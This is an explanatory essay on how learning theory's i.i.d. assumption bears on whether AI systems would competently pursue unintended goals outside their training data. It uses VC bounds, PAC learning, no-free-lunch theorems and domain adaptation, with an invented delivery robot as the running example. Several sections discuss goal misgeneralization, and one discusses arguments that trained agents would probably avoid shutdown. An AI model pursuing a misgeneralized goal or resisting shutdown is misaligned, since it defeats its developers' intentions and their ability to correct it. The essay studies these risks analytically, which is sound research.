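# The i.i.d. assumption in learning theory and doubts that AI systems would pursue goals outside their training data

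## The objection and the terms it needs

Machine learning builds programs by fitting them to examples instead of having people write the rules by hand. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that explains when this works. Its standard results assume that the examples, both in training and in later use, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same probability distribution. Under that assumption, a program that does well on enough training examples will very likely do well on new ones, and the theory can quantify how likely. The same results give no such figure for examples from a different distribution.

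This limit matters in a dispute about AI safety. Some researchers worry that a system could carry its skills into situations unlike those it trained on and use them there for an end that nobody intended. Others doubt this, reasoning that training constrains a network only on data like its training data, so its behaviour outside that range is arbitrary and therefore not the pursuit of a goal. One explanation for the doubt is that researchers who learned the field under the i.i.d. assumption came to expect only noise beyond the training data. This explanation is a guess about what people think and why, and it could be wrong even if the doubters' reasoning is mistaken.

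### Training, loss and distribution

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one to label photographs, an engineer runs a procedure that feeds it a photograph, compares its answer with the correct label and computes a loss, a number that is large when the answer is bad. The procedure then uses gradient descent, which adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next photograph.

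Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the textbook version in symbols. The training sample consists of m examples z₁, …, zₘ, each an independent draw from a distribution D. Write ℓ(h, z) for the loss of a rule h on an example z. Then:

- the risk of h is its expected loss on a fresh draw from D, R(h) = E[ℓ(h, z)];
- the empirical risk of h is its average loss on the sample, R̂(h) = (ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, zₘ)) / m.

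The engineer cares about the risk but can compute only the empirical risk. Empirical risk minimization chooses the rule with the lowest average loss on the sample and relies on i.i.d. sampling to keep the two numbers close. The usual test also relies on i.i.d. sampling. The engineer sets aside a random share of the data, trains on the rest, and measures performance on the share set aside. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a pass on this test as a kind of contract, which covers average performance on future data from the training distribution but not on other data.

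The computer scientist Sara Beery told a class at MIT in 2024 that the match between training and use "is never true in the real world", if only because the world changes after the data are collected. For example, a model trained on street pictures of Cambridge starts to fail when there is snow on the ground. A manufacturer may also update the cameras, or a rare category may become common. These are distribution shifts, which are differences between the training distribution and the one a model meets in use. An input is out of distribution if the training distribution never or almost never produces it. A shift can happen without any such input. When a rare category becomes common, each picture may still look familiar. Dietterich (2025) wrote in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that a system's error can be arbitrarily large if it operates mostly in a region that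 its training data cover poorly.

Some systems choose actions instead of labels. A policy is a rule that chooses actions from observations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) fits policies into the same framework by treating states or histories of observations as inputs and actions as outputs. Policies are usually trained by reinforcement learning, which uses a reward for good results in place of correct labels. A policy's actions affect what it observes next, so it can itself cause a distribution shift.

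### A delivery robot

Imagine a delivery robot that learns by reinforcement in several hundred office buildings. It earns a reward each time it sets a parcel down on the parcel desk, and in every one of these buildings the desk stands at the end of the corridor. "Go to the desk" and "go to the end of the corridor" then fit its training equally well. A robot that follows either rule collects the full reward everywhere. Holding some buildings back for a test does not help, since the desk stands at the end in those too. The rules come apart only in a building where the desk is halfway along, next to the lifts, and the robot has never trained in one. (The robot is invented, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a real experiment of this shape, using a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level.)

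*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines two terms that fit this predicament. Two goals are ambiguous on a set of training situations if, in each situation, the same policies are optimal for both goals. The unintended goal diverges substantially from the intended one if, in some further situation, every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal does very badly by the intended one. The robot's two goals meet both conditions, with the halfway desk as the further situation. As Shah and colleagues explain for the general case, the rule the robot learns depends on chance effects, such as the random initial values of its weights, and on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one rule over others that fit the data equally well.

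### The risk argument

In the new building, the robot might roll past the desk, open a fire door, wait for someone with a trolley to pass, and leave the parcel by the far wall. Or it might turn in circles beside the lifts until its battery ran out. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, would call the circling capability misgeneralization, because the policy acts incompetently. They would call the trip to the wall goal misgeneralization, because the policy competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues make the same distinction, excluding from goal misgeneralization any model that "breaks" or "acts randomly".

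The distinction matters because progress in AI affects the two failures differently. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that scores those outcomes. Better predictions would probably stop the circling. But if the scoring part ranks the far wall above the desk, better predictions only get the parcel to the wall more reliably. Langosco and colleagues observe that incompetence causes accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists goal misgeneralization among the ways a model can come to have goals that conflict with its developers' intentions.

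*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire AI, offers one reason why skills might survive a shift that the goal does not. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. When the model uses the rule, its code fails or its bridge calculation makes no sense, and a model that is good at finding errors will trace the failure to the rule and drop it. A slightly wrong goal produces no such signal. The robot that misjudges a doorway bumps into the frame and can correct its course, but if its goal is to reach the end of the corridor, it gets no sign of error when it passes the desk. The post offers an argument rather than an experiment, and the argument assumes that the system already pursues some goal in the new setting, which the doubters dispute.

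### The objection at full strength

Gradient descent changes a weight only in response to the loss on some training example, so it neither measures nor improves what the network does with inputs that never occur in training. Competence is also rare among possible behaviours, since there are far more ways to fail to get a parcel down a corridor than to succeed. Suppose the trip to the far wall takes twenty decisions, with five possible actions at each and only one that works. If the robot's actions in an unfamiliar building were independent and equally likely, its chance of arriving would be one in 5²⁰, or about one in 95 trillion. On this view, the robot is extremely unlikely to pursue a goal out of distribution, and we should expect it to circle beside the lifts instead.

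A forum post, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, makes the idea more precise. It starts from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that any part of a model that is hardly ever used on the training examples "can't be intelligent". A failure that is both harmful and clever must therefore reuse parts that training did exercise. The post goes further and conjectures that an agent too far out of distribution to be aligned "won't act intelligently either". This is a better argument than the one from long odds because it supplies a mechanism. The robot's skill and its aim come from the same training on the same buildings, so they ought to fail together.

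The post itself raises the main difficulty, which is that a situation can be new to an agent as a whole but familiar to its parts. In the building with the halfway desk, only the desk's position has changed, so the machinery that deals with door handles, floors and people meets nothing unfamiliar. According to one of the replies, working machinery must have been at work during training and in some sense does the same thing afterwards, but it need not therefore aim at the same goal. That seems right, because Christiano's premise is that a clever failure must draw on trained skills, and the trip to the far wall uses only trained skills.

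Doubt about goals can also come from observing language models. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, wrote that their unexpected behaviour almost never comes from a clearly defined goal, and that it depends on small details of the prompt and the random seed. Such an observation can be correct even if no argument from learning theory supports it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) has since made it measurable by comparing how much of a model's error is the same on every attempt with how much varies between attempts.

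### Four claims inside one word

The objection leans heavily on the word "arbitrary", which can stand for any of these claims:

1. No theorem guarantees good behaviour out of distribution.
2. The training data do not determine behaviour there.
3. Behaviour there is random.
4. Behaviour there is incompetent.

The question is whether claim 1 or claim 2 supports claim 3 or claim 4.

Claim 1 holds for the standard i.i.d. theorems, which give no guarantees about other distributions without further assumptions. But the lack of a proof doesn't show how a system will behave on those distributions. The theorems guarantee neither that a robot will find the relocated desk nor that it will circle beside the lifts.

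Claim 2 is also secure. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats it as true by definition, since empirical risk minimization scores a rule only on data from the training distribution. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a more general version by counting functions from n possible inputs to k possible outputs. Once the correct outputs for m inputs are known, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions still fit, and at any other input they divide equally among the k outputs. In their example, with 19 inputs and 19 outputs, the data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The function f(x) = x fits and gives f(0) = 0. The function f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic modulo 19, also fits but gives f(0) = 9. The data don't determine which is correct, even though neither function is random.

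Claim 3 requires the further assumption that training picks among the fitting functions with equal probability. Ebtekar and colleagues warn against treating an "arbitrary" choice among these functions as a random one, since it might do better or worse. When D'Amour and colleagues write that a training pipeline returns "an arbitrarily chosen predictor", they mean that the pipeline is sensitive only to performance on i.i.d. data and so cannot tell the candidates apart. Suppose an engineer trains ten delivery robots that differ only in their random starting weights, and six go to the desk and four to the far wall. Nobody could have predicted which robots would do which, but each may still do the same thing in every building with a moved desk, for as long as it runs. The engineer's uncertainty about which rule training will produce does not make the rule itself erratic.

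The counting result also poses a problem for the objection because it applies to all inputs outside the sample, whatever their distribution, including a new building with the desk in its usual place. If training chose evenly among all the functions that fit, the robot would circle there too, and no network would pass a test on held-out data. Networks do pass such tests, so their inductive bias must strongly favour some of these functions over others, and the figure of one in 95 trillion does not apply to any robot that has learned something. Experiments are needed to determine whether the same bias still produces orderly behaviour once the desk has moved. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the similar question of whether knowing an agent's training pipeline is enough to predict what it will do in unseen environments.

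Claims 3 and 4 are also independent of each other. A robot that always stops at the lifts is useless but predictable, while one that drives expertly to the desk on some days and to the far wall on others is unpredictable without being incompetent. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2024) describes unpredictability out of distribution as the conventional wisdom, but reports that predictions often drift towards a constant value instead. That behaviour is orderly, but it is not the pursuit of a goal, so refuting claim 3 does not establish the risk argument.

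Claim 2 does not favour the doubters either. Ebtekar and colleagues define "saferous" to mean safe as long as some condition holds, and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training and lapses in deployment, then training on safe responses is also training on saferous ones. The training data are therefore as consistent with organized harm after deployment as they are with noise.

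Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue for risk from much the same premise. They consider the set of all goals consistent with the rewards in training, and a new situation in which the agent can shut down or avoid shutdown. In the reconstruction by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, their proof assumes that every goal in the set is equally likely. For any goal under which shutting down is best, swapping the reward for the shutdown state with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives another goal that fits the training just as well. Under the new goal, shutting down is no longer best for a sufficiently patient agent. As the number of such states grows, the goals that favour shutdown become a small minority. Treating all goals as equally likely therefore yields a capable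 agent that probably avoids shutdown, whereas treating all actions as equally likely yields random behaviour. But the agent's capability is assumed, and the training data don't justify treating either goals or actions as equally likely.

Thorstad rejects the even spread over goals. He argues that a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across an albino snake, because networks learn features such as theft and apply them to new cases. He means this as a criticism of an argument for risk, but it applies equally to the expectation of noise. If learned features govern behaviour in unseen situations, then what the robot does beside the lifts depends on which feature training tied to the reward. In every building it trained in, the desk was at the end of the corridor, so training could have tied the reward to either one.

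## 1971 to 1996: guarantees for data from one distribution

Suppose an engineer writes one rule for the delivery robot, tries it in 10,000 buildings and finds that it fails in 2% of them. Its failure rate in further buildings from the same source is very probably close to 2%, because over many independent trials the relative frequency of an event settles near its probability. Jacob Bernoulli proved this in the early eighteenth century. The argument fails for a trained rule, because the choice of rule depends on the data. Gradient descent searches through a huge number of rules and keeps one because it did well on the sample, and among enough rules some will do well by luck.

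Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, worked out when a version of the argument still holds. They considered a class of events and a single sample of independent trials, and asked when the largest gap between relative frequency and probability, across all events in the class, shrinks to zero as the sample grows. In learning, each event is "rule h makes a mistake", so the relative frequency is the empirical risk of h and the probability is its risk. They had drafted the proofs by July 1966 and announced the results in 1968.

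Empirical risk minimization works when the gap between risk and empirical risk is small for every rule in the class. If no gap exceeds 0.03, the rule with the lowest empirical risk has a risk at most 0.06 above that of the best rule in the class, because chance in the sample can make the chosen rule look up to 0.03 better than it is and the best rule look up to 0.03 worse.

The gap does not always shrink. One example in the 1971 paper is the class of all open sets on the interval from 0 to 1. If points are drawn uniformly from the interval, one can cover every point in any sample with tiny segments whose total length is as small as one likes. The resulting set contains every point in the sample and almost nothing else, so its relative frequency is 1 and its probability is near 0. Any guarantee therefore requires some limit on the class.

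### The bound for a finite class

The simplest restriction is to allow only finitely many rules. Let H be the class of rules, |H| the number of rules, and n the number of training examples. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the parcel misses the desk and 0 if it arrives. The textbook derivation takes three steps.

1. Fix one rule h before looking at the data. Its losses on the examples are n independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with expected value R(h). Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers strays from its expected value, gives P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).
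2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). So the probability that any rule in H has a gap of t or more is at most 2|H|·exp(−2nt²).
3. Set this last quantity equal to δ, the chance of failure that the engineer will accept, and solve for t. The answer is t = √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H has a gap of at most t, including the rule that training picks, regardless of how it is picked. Hoeffding's inequality alone could not prove this bound for the chosen rule, because that rule depends on the whole sample, which means its losses on the examples are not independent of one another.

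Twenty yes-or-no settings allow a class H of 2²⁰ rules, or about a million. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is about 13.86 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69, so t = √(17.55/20,000), or about 0.03. For a single rule fixed in advance, the same formula gives 0.014. Searching a million rules therefore only about doubles the margin, and searching a trillion would raise it to 0.04.

The proof needs independence to apply Hoeffding's inequality. If the engineer collected all 10,000 examples from repeated runs in one building, the average would approach the failure rate for that building, which might be far from the rate elsewhere. Identical distribution justifies the words "each with expected value R(h)". Hoeffding's inequality also holds for independent examples from 10,000 different distributions, but the average would then approach the mean of 10,000 different risks, which need not be close to the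 risk on the next example. The union bound and the algebra in the last step need neither assumption.

### Both robot rules pass

The bound applies to the robot if each building counts as one example. Each building is drawn from the training distribution D, and the robot's delivery there has a loss of 0 or 1. The robot's actions affect what it observes inside a building, but the buildings are still independent draws. For a class of a million rules, the bound is a loose 0.15 with 400 buildings and the 0.03 calculated above with 10,000.

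Suppose the class contains both "go to the desk" and "go to the end of the corridor". Each has zero loss in every building that D can produce, so its empirical risk and its risk are both 0. The gap between them is also 0, which is below the bound.

Let Q be a distribution over buildings where the desk is halfway along the corridor. The desk rule still has risk 0 under Q, but the corridor-end rule has risk 1. The derivation doesn't involve Q, so it puts no limit on how far a rule's risk under Q can differ from its risk under D. More data from D would not help, because although ten million training buildings would bring t below 0.001, both rules would still make no errors on them. From 2000 onwards, researchers in domain adaptation obtained limits by adding assumptions about how the two distributions are related.

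Another rule could be "go to the end of the corridor if the desk is there, and otherwise turn in circles beside the lifts", which also has zero loss throughout D. The theorem therefore applies equally to a robot that pursues the intended goal, one that competently pursues a different goal and one that stops acting competently. Anyone who expects the robot to stop acting competently must be relying on some other premise.

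### Infinitely many rules

The weights of a network are, at least in idealized form, real numbers, so a class of networks is infinite and a bound that depends on ln|H| is useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways the rules in a class can label a finite set of points. Their growth function, G(r), is the largest such count for any set of r points. For example, a threshold rule on a line labels every point up to the threshold "yes" and every point beyond it "no". There are infinitely many thresholds, but they can label r different points in only r + 1 ways, out of 2ʳ conceivable ones.

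They proved that the growth function of any class either equals 2ʳ for every r or never exceeds rᵏ + 1, where k is the first r at which it falls short of 2ʳ. They also proved that the probability of a gap above ε somewhere in the class is at most

4·G(2n)·exp(−ε²n/8),

provided that n is at least 2/ε². When the growth function is only a power of n, the exponential eventually overwhelms it and the bound goes to zero. For the threshold rules, with n = 10,000 and a 5% chance of failure, ε comes to about 0.11. That is looser than the figure for a million rules, but it covers an infinite class.

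The 2n in the formula comes from a step in the proof that relies on the i.i.d. assumption. Vapnik and Chervonenkis imagined a second sample of the same size and compared each rule's error rate on the two samples. They then shuffled all 2n examples between the samples. Because every example is an independent draw from the same distribution, every shuffle is equally likely, and a shuffle rarely puts most of a rule's mistakes in one sample. The argument would fail if the imaginary sample came from buildings with the desk halfway along. The difference in buildings, rather than chance, would then cause the corridor-end rule to make no mistakes on the real sample and get every imaginary example wrong.

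The standard measure of the size of an infinite class is now its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) defines it as the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of points if, for every subset of them, some rule in the class outputs yes for exactly the points in that subset. Intervals on a line shatter any two points but cannot shatter three, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. Unions of up to s intervals have dimension 2s. A class that shatters d points contains at least 2ᵈ rules, so the dimension of a finite class is at most log₂|H|, which is about 20 for the robot's class of a million.

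### Valiant and PAC learning

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, the computer scientist Valiant (1984) added the requirement that learning take a feasible number of steps. He wanted machines that provably learn whole classes of useful concepts. His learner can request positive examples of a concept, which arrive with whatever relative frequencies they have in nature. It may also be able to ask an oracle, such as a human expert, whether a particular input is an example.

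Computer scientists now call this framework PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". In its general form, a learner given enough independent examples must, with probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"), return a rule with error at most ε ("approximately correct"). It must do this for every target concept in the class, every distribution, and every choice of ε and δ. Blumer and colleagues state explicitly that one fixed distribution both generates the examples and determines the error. They proved that, leaving computing time aside, a class is learnable in this sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

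Theorists call these guarantees distribution-free because they hold for any distribution, provided that the learner's training and test data both come from it. They do not protect against distribution shift, although the name can suggest that they do. A guarantee of this kind covers a robot that trains and works in offices, or one that trains and works in hospitals, but not one that trains in offices and then works in hospitals.

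In his closing remarks, Valiant discussed inputs from outside the distribution. He imagined a robot that has discovered how to recognize elephants and teaches other robots by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears. Teacher and pupils must agree on the overwhelming majority of natural inputs, but Valiant wrote, "Their behavior on unnatural inputs is irrelevant". He expected that a concept's meaning might vary substantially between individuals as it spread through a population, and he suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations "may be meaningless activities".

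This passage is good evidence that one founder of the field put behaviour outside the distribution beyond the scope of his theory, but much weaker evidence that he expected such behaviour to be noisy. If the data fail to determine the rule, we would expect its meaning to vary between individuals, but each individual could still apply its own version perfectly consistently. Valiant's learners return Boolean expressions, which combine yes-or-no properties using "and", "or" and "not". Such an expression has a fixed value for any complete setting of its variables, natural or unnatural. If readers learned anything about unfamiliar inputs from the passage, it was probably to ignore them.

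Valiant's original definition includes a guarantee for unnatural inputs. It requires that the learned program never wrongly output yes on any input, and uses the distribution only to limit how often the program wrongly outputs no. Blumer and colleagues give an example of a learner that meets this requirement. The concept is "medium build" for men, defined as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0", which is a rectangle on a chart of weight against height. The learner takes a correctly labeled sample of men, draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples, and outputs yes inside it and no outside. Since the true concept is also a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, the learned rectangle must lie within it.

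The rule correctly classifies a man of 400 pounds, far heavier than anyone in the sample, as not of medium build. But if the sample happened to contain nobody of medium build below 155 pounds, the rule would also reject every man of 151 pounds. In a population full of medium-build men of that weight, it would be wrong about nearly everybody of medium build, and its errors would be systematic. The guarantee against wrongly accepting someone would still hold, but it depends on the assumption that the true concept is a rectangle, not on i.i.d. sampling.

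### No free lunch

If learning theory contains a reason to expect noise, it is most likely in a theorem by David Wolpert. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) studied off-training-set error, which counts mistakes only on inputs absent from the sample. Loosely stated, the result is that for any two learning algorithms, each has the lower error on as many targets as the other. This holds even when one algorithm is cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on held-out data, and the other is "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one that does worst.

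*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates such theorems with bowls of oatmeal. Three bits describe a bowl (hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not), so there are eight kinds. The learner has to predict whether a bowl is tasty (T) or not (N). Suppose it has seen six of the eight kinds and none was tasty. The remaining two kinds can be labeled in four ways, all consistent with the data. The table gives the error of two learners under each labeling.

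| True labels of the two unseen kinds | Error of a learner that predicts N, N | Error of a learner that predicts N, T |
|---|---|---|
| N, N | 0 | ½ |
| N, T | ½ | 0 |
| T, N | ½ | 1 |
| T, T | 1 | ½ |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Any other pair of predictions would give the same four errors in some order, so every learner has an average error of one half, the same as tossing a coin.

The average is taken over the rows, which are the possible truths. Each column describes a learner whose predictions are already fixed. The learner that predicts N, N labels every bowl "not tasty", so its predictions contain no noise. Its average error is still one half, because the table gives equal weight to the truths that make it right and the truths that make it wrong. A robot that always drives to the end of the corridor would have the same average error if one averaged over every possible view of where the parcel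 ought to go. We therefore can't tell from an average error of one half whether the robot will drive to the far wall or turn in circles.

The equal weighting has also drawn criticism. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, which showed that the weighting amounts to assuming a universe where the label of every unseen case is a fair coin toss, however many cases one has seen. Nobody can learn in such a universe, so all algorithms do equally badly there. Wolpert anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that any other weighting might favour either algorithm and that whoever claims an advantage for one has to justify the weighting behind it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the claim of equivalence also depends on a weighting, and that Wolpert has not justified his. I.i.d. theory needs no such weighting, since it assumes only that some unknown distribution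 generates the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also quote Wolpert's caution that he did not claim all algorithms are equivalent in practice.

"Unseen" also means something different from "out of distribution". Hot, bright, reeking oatmeal might make up an eighth of all breakfasts and still be missing from a small sample by chance. Nearly every photograph a classifier is given in use is unseen in Wolpert's sense, including all those in an ordinary held-out test from the training distribution. The theorem, like the counting result of Ebtekar and colleagues, is therefore not specific to buildings where the desk has moved.

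### How Wolpert's theorem fits with the bound

Wolpert wrote that even with low training error, a small VC dimension and a large sample, one cannot say that off-training-set error is probably small. This seems to contradict Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Under the finite-class bound, there is a 95% probability that every gap between training error and expected error is below 0.03, whatever the target.

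There is hardly a conflict in the oatmeal example. Eight kinds of bowl can be labeled in 256 ways, and for a class of 256 rules and six examples the bound is 0.88, which is nearly worthless. Thousands of independent draws would make the bound tight, but the sample would then include every common kind of bowl.

Suppose that coin tosses decide the label of every input in an enormous collection, and that the engineer draws 10,000 inputs and searches her class of a million rules. Each rule has a risk very close to one half. The bound gives a 95% chance that no rule has an empirical risk below about 0.47, so the engineer would see that nothing fits and give up. If a rule did fit the sample by chance, the labels of the remaining inputs would still be coin tosses, which is the case Wolpert's warning describes. The bound limits how often this happens, but it does not give the probability that a rule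 is good once the engineer has seen it fit.

Engineers regularly find rules from small classes that fit large samples. In a coin-toss world this would almost never happen, so their success is a sign that the problems they work on have some structure. But that structure could exist only in the training distribution. The desk's position is regular in the robot's training buildings, for example, and the corridor-end rule fails in other buildings because it relies on that regularity.

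### Inductive bias

Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker version of Wolpert's theorem that needs no weighting. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation where it does badly and another learner does well. Every such learner must therefore have an inductive bias that suits some situations and not others. They do not see this as a problem for learning theory, because standard methods take their bias as an explicit input. Empirical risk minimization takes both a sample and a hypothesis class, and its guarantee is relative to the class. If the class contains a good rule, the method will find one nearly as good. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most training errors, converges by the same mathematics on the worst rule in the class, so the two do not seem equally justified.

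The comparison also assumes i.i.d. sampling, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald state explicitly. Empirical risk minimization uses a rule's past performance as a guide to its future performance, and i.i.d. sampling makes that reasonable. They say the assumption can be relaxed to stationarity, where the statistical properties of the process generating the data stay the same over time, "but not much beyond". A building where the desk has been moved falls well outside even this weaker assumption.

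Large neural networks are hard to explain with this account, because their hypothesis class seems to exclude almost nothing. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues found that image networks could fit random labels on their training photographs, although the same kind of network does well on new photographs when trained on real labels. A class that can fit arbitrary labels on a large sample has a VC dimension at least as large as the sample, which makes the VC bound useless. Many researchers concluded that explaining the success of deep learning required a new theory of generalization.

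*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that the bounds needed to explain why deep networks generalize had existed for decades. These bounds depend more on which rules a learner prefers, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, than on how many rules it could represent. His main example is a polynomial of very high order with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The polynomial can fit any set of points, but when the points lie on a straight line, the polynomial that fits them with the smallest penalty is that line, with all the higher terms set to zero. Past the last data point, the fitted rule continues straight. New data there may not follow the line, but the rule's behaviour is predictable, not random.

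The simplest bound of this type needs only a small change to the derivation for a finite class. Instead of allowing every rule the same chance of failure, the engineer assigns each rule h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with weights that add up to at most 1, and allows it a chance of P(h)·δ. The chances still sum to at most δ, even if the list of rules is infinite, provided that it is countable. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule on the list then satisfies

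R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

If P gives equal weight to every hypothesis in a finite class, ln(1/P(h)) becomes ln|H|. The result is the earlier bound, except that ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ) because this version limits the gap in only one direction. The weights do not have to be correct for the bound to hold, but a poor choice makes it loose.

Wilson gives more weight to rules with short descriptions. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the rule. Nobody can compute it in general, but the size of the compressed model file puts an upper limit on it. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 1,000 bits has a risk at most about 0.19 above its empirical risk. A model that needs 100,000 bits gets a margin of about 1.9, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. The formula does not include the number of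 weights, so a network with a billion weights can have a useful bound if it compresses well enough for the amount of data.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single rule to a distribution over rules. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution from the one the engineer fixed beforehand. The divergence can be smaller when many nearby rules work equally well, because training does not have to single out one of them. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used bounds of this kind in 2022 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. For a network with millions of weights, they showed that the error on new photographs is at most 16.6%, with at least 95% probability, compared with 90% for random guessing.

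Why trained networks compress so well is less settled. Wilson thinks that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that give simple rules take up far more room than those that give complicated ones. He cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew weights at random, instead of using gradient descent, until a network reached a low training loss. Networks found this way were competitive on new data with networks trained in the usual way. This bears on the claim that a network's behaviour outside its training data is random, because even choosing at random among the weights that fit is very different from giving every function that fits an equal chance.

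These results explain how large networks can do well on new data from the training distribution. Wilson states the countable-hypothesis bound for independent examples, and it limits the expected loss on data from the same process. The versions for language models allow the words of a text to depend on one another, but they too apply to text from the same source as the training data. The 16.6% figure is no guarantee for photographs from a different camera. Other branches of learning theory do not assume i.i.d. data, and some of their theorems from 2024 to 2026 link behaviour in training to behaviour elsewhere.

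A preference for short descriptions gives some reason not to expect noise from the robot when the desk is moved. "Go to the desk" and "go to the end of the corridor" are both short. "Go to the end of the corridor, but turn in circles if the desk is elsewhere" needs an extra clause that brings no benefit in training, so a learner that prefers simple rules should avoid it. But this argument assumes that what is short in English is also short in the weights of a network. A robot might, for instance, recognize the end of a corridor partly by the desk that always stands there, and it would then need no extra clause to get lost when the desk moves.

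Wilson argues that networks learn which inputs to treat as similar and can therefore extrapolate, so he does not expect them to produce noise as soon as an input falls outside their training data. In his example, which draws on work he and colleagues published in 2016, a network learns to predict the angle at which a face is tilted. It can accurately predict a tilt of 60 degrees after training only on angles far from 60.

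## From 2000: domain adaptation theory

A theorem that covers a distribution other than the training distribution needs some assumption about how the two are related. In 2000, the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira studied one such assumption, covariate shift, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Under covariate shift, the inputs after training come from a different distribution, but the correct output for any given input stays the same. The delivery robot faces a covariate shift if it trains mostly in buildings with short corridors and then works mostly in buildings with long ones. It also faces one if someone moves the desk to a point halfway along the corridor, because the parcel still belongs on the desk.

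### Importance weighting

Suppose that 80% of the training buildings have short corridors and 20% have long ones, and that the robot will later work in equal numbers of each. The engineer can correct for this by multiplying the loss in each training building by an importance weight, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is the probability of input x in training and q(x) is its probability in use. Short corridors get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and long ones get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average loss then has the right expected value, because p(x) cancels:

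Σ p(x)·w(x)·ℓ(h, x) = Σ q(x)·ℓ(h, x).

If a rule fails in 1% of buildings with short corridors and 10% of those with long ones, its risk is 0.028 in training and 0.055 in use. The weighted average estimates 0.055 without any deliveries in the new mix of buildings.

The cancellation fails for any input with p(x) = 0 and q(x) above 0. The weight for a building with the desk halfway along would require dividing by zero, and the training sample contains no such building to weight. A very small p(x) also causes problems. If one training building in 10,000 has a halfway desk, and half of the buildings in use do, the weight is 5,000. A sample of 10,000 training buildings has a 37% chance of containing no halfway desk. If it contains one, the estimate for half of the robot's future work depends on a single delivery.

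Shimodaira's analysis also showed that weights are sometimes unnecessary. As Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3*, if the model can represent the true relation between inputs and outputs, the true rule has the lowest possible expected loss at every input, and therefore under both distributions. But training must still find that rule, and data from the robot's training buildings cannot distinguish the desk rule from the corridor-end rule.

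### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped the assumption that the labeling rule stays the same. They call the domain that supplies the labeled training data the source, and the domain where the classifier will work the target. In their example, a company trains a spam filter on the mail of existing users and then gives it to a new user, whose mail is different. For every rule in a class H, they proved that

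target error ≤ source error + ½·HΔH-divergence + λ.

- Source error is the rule's risk on the training distribution.
- The HΔH-divergence depends on how often rules in H disagree with one another. For any two rules, compare the share of inputs on which they disagree in the source with the same share in the target. Half the divergence is the largest difference between these shares for any pair in H.
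- λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves. It is small only if one rule works well in both domains.

Suppose the filter misclassifies 2% of the existing users' mail. Some pair of filters in H disagrees on 10% of that mail and 40% of the new user's mail, and no pair has a larger gap between the two rates, so half the divergence is 0.30. The best filter for both domains combined misclassifies 2% of the old mail and 3% of the new, so λ is 0.05. The new user's error rate is at most 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.37.

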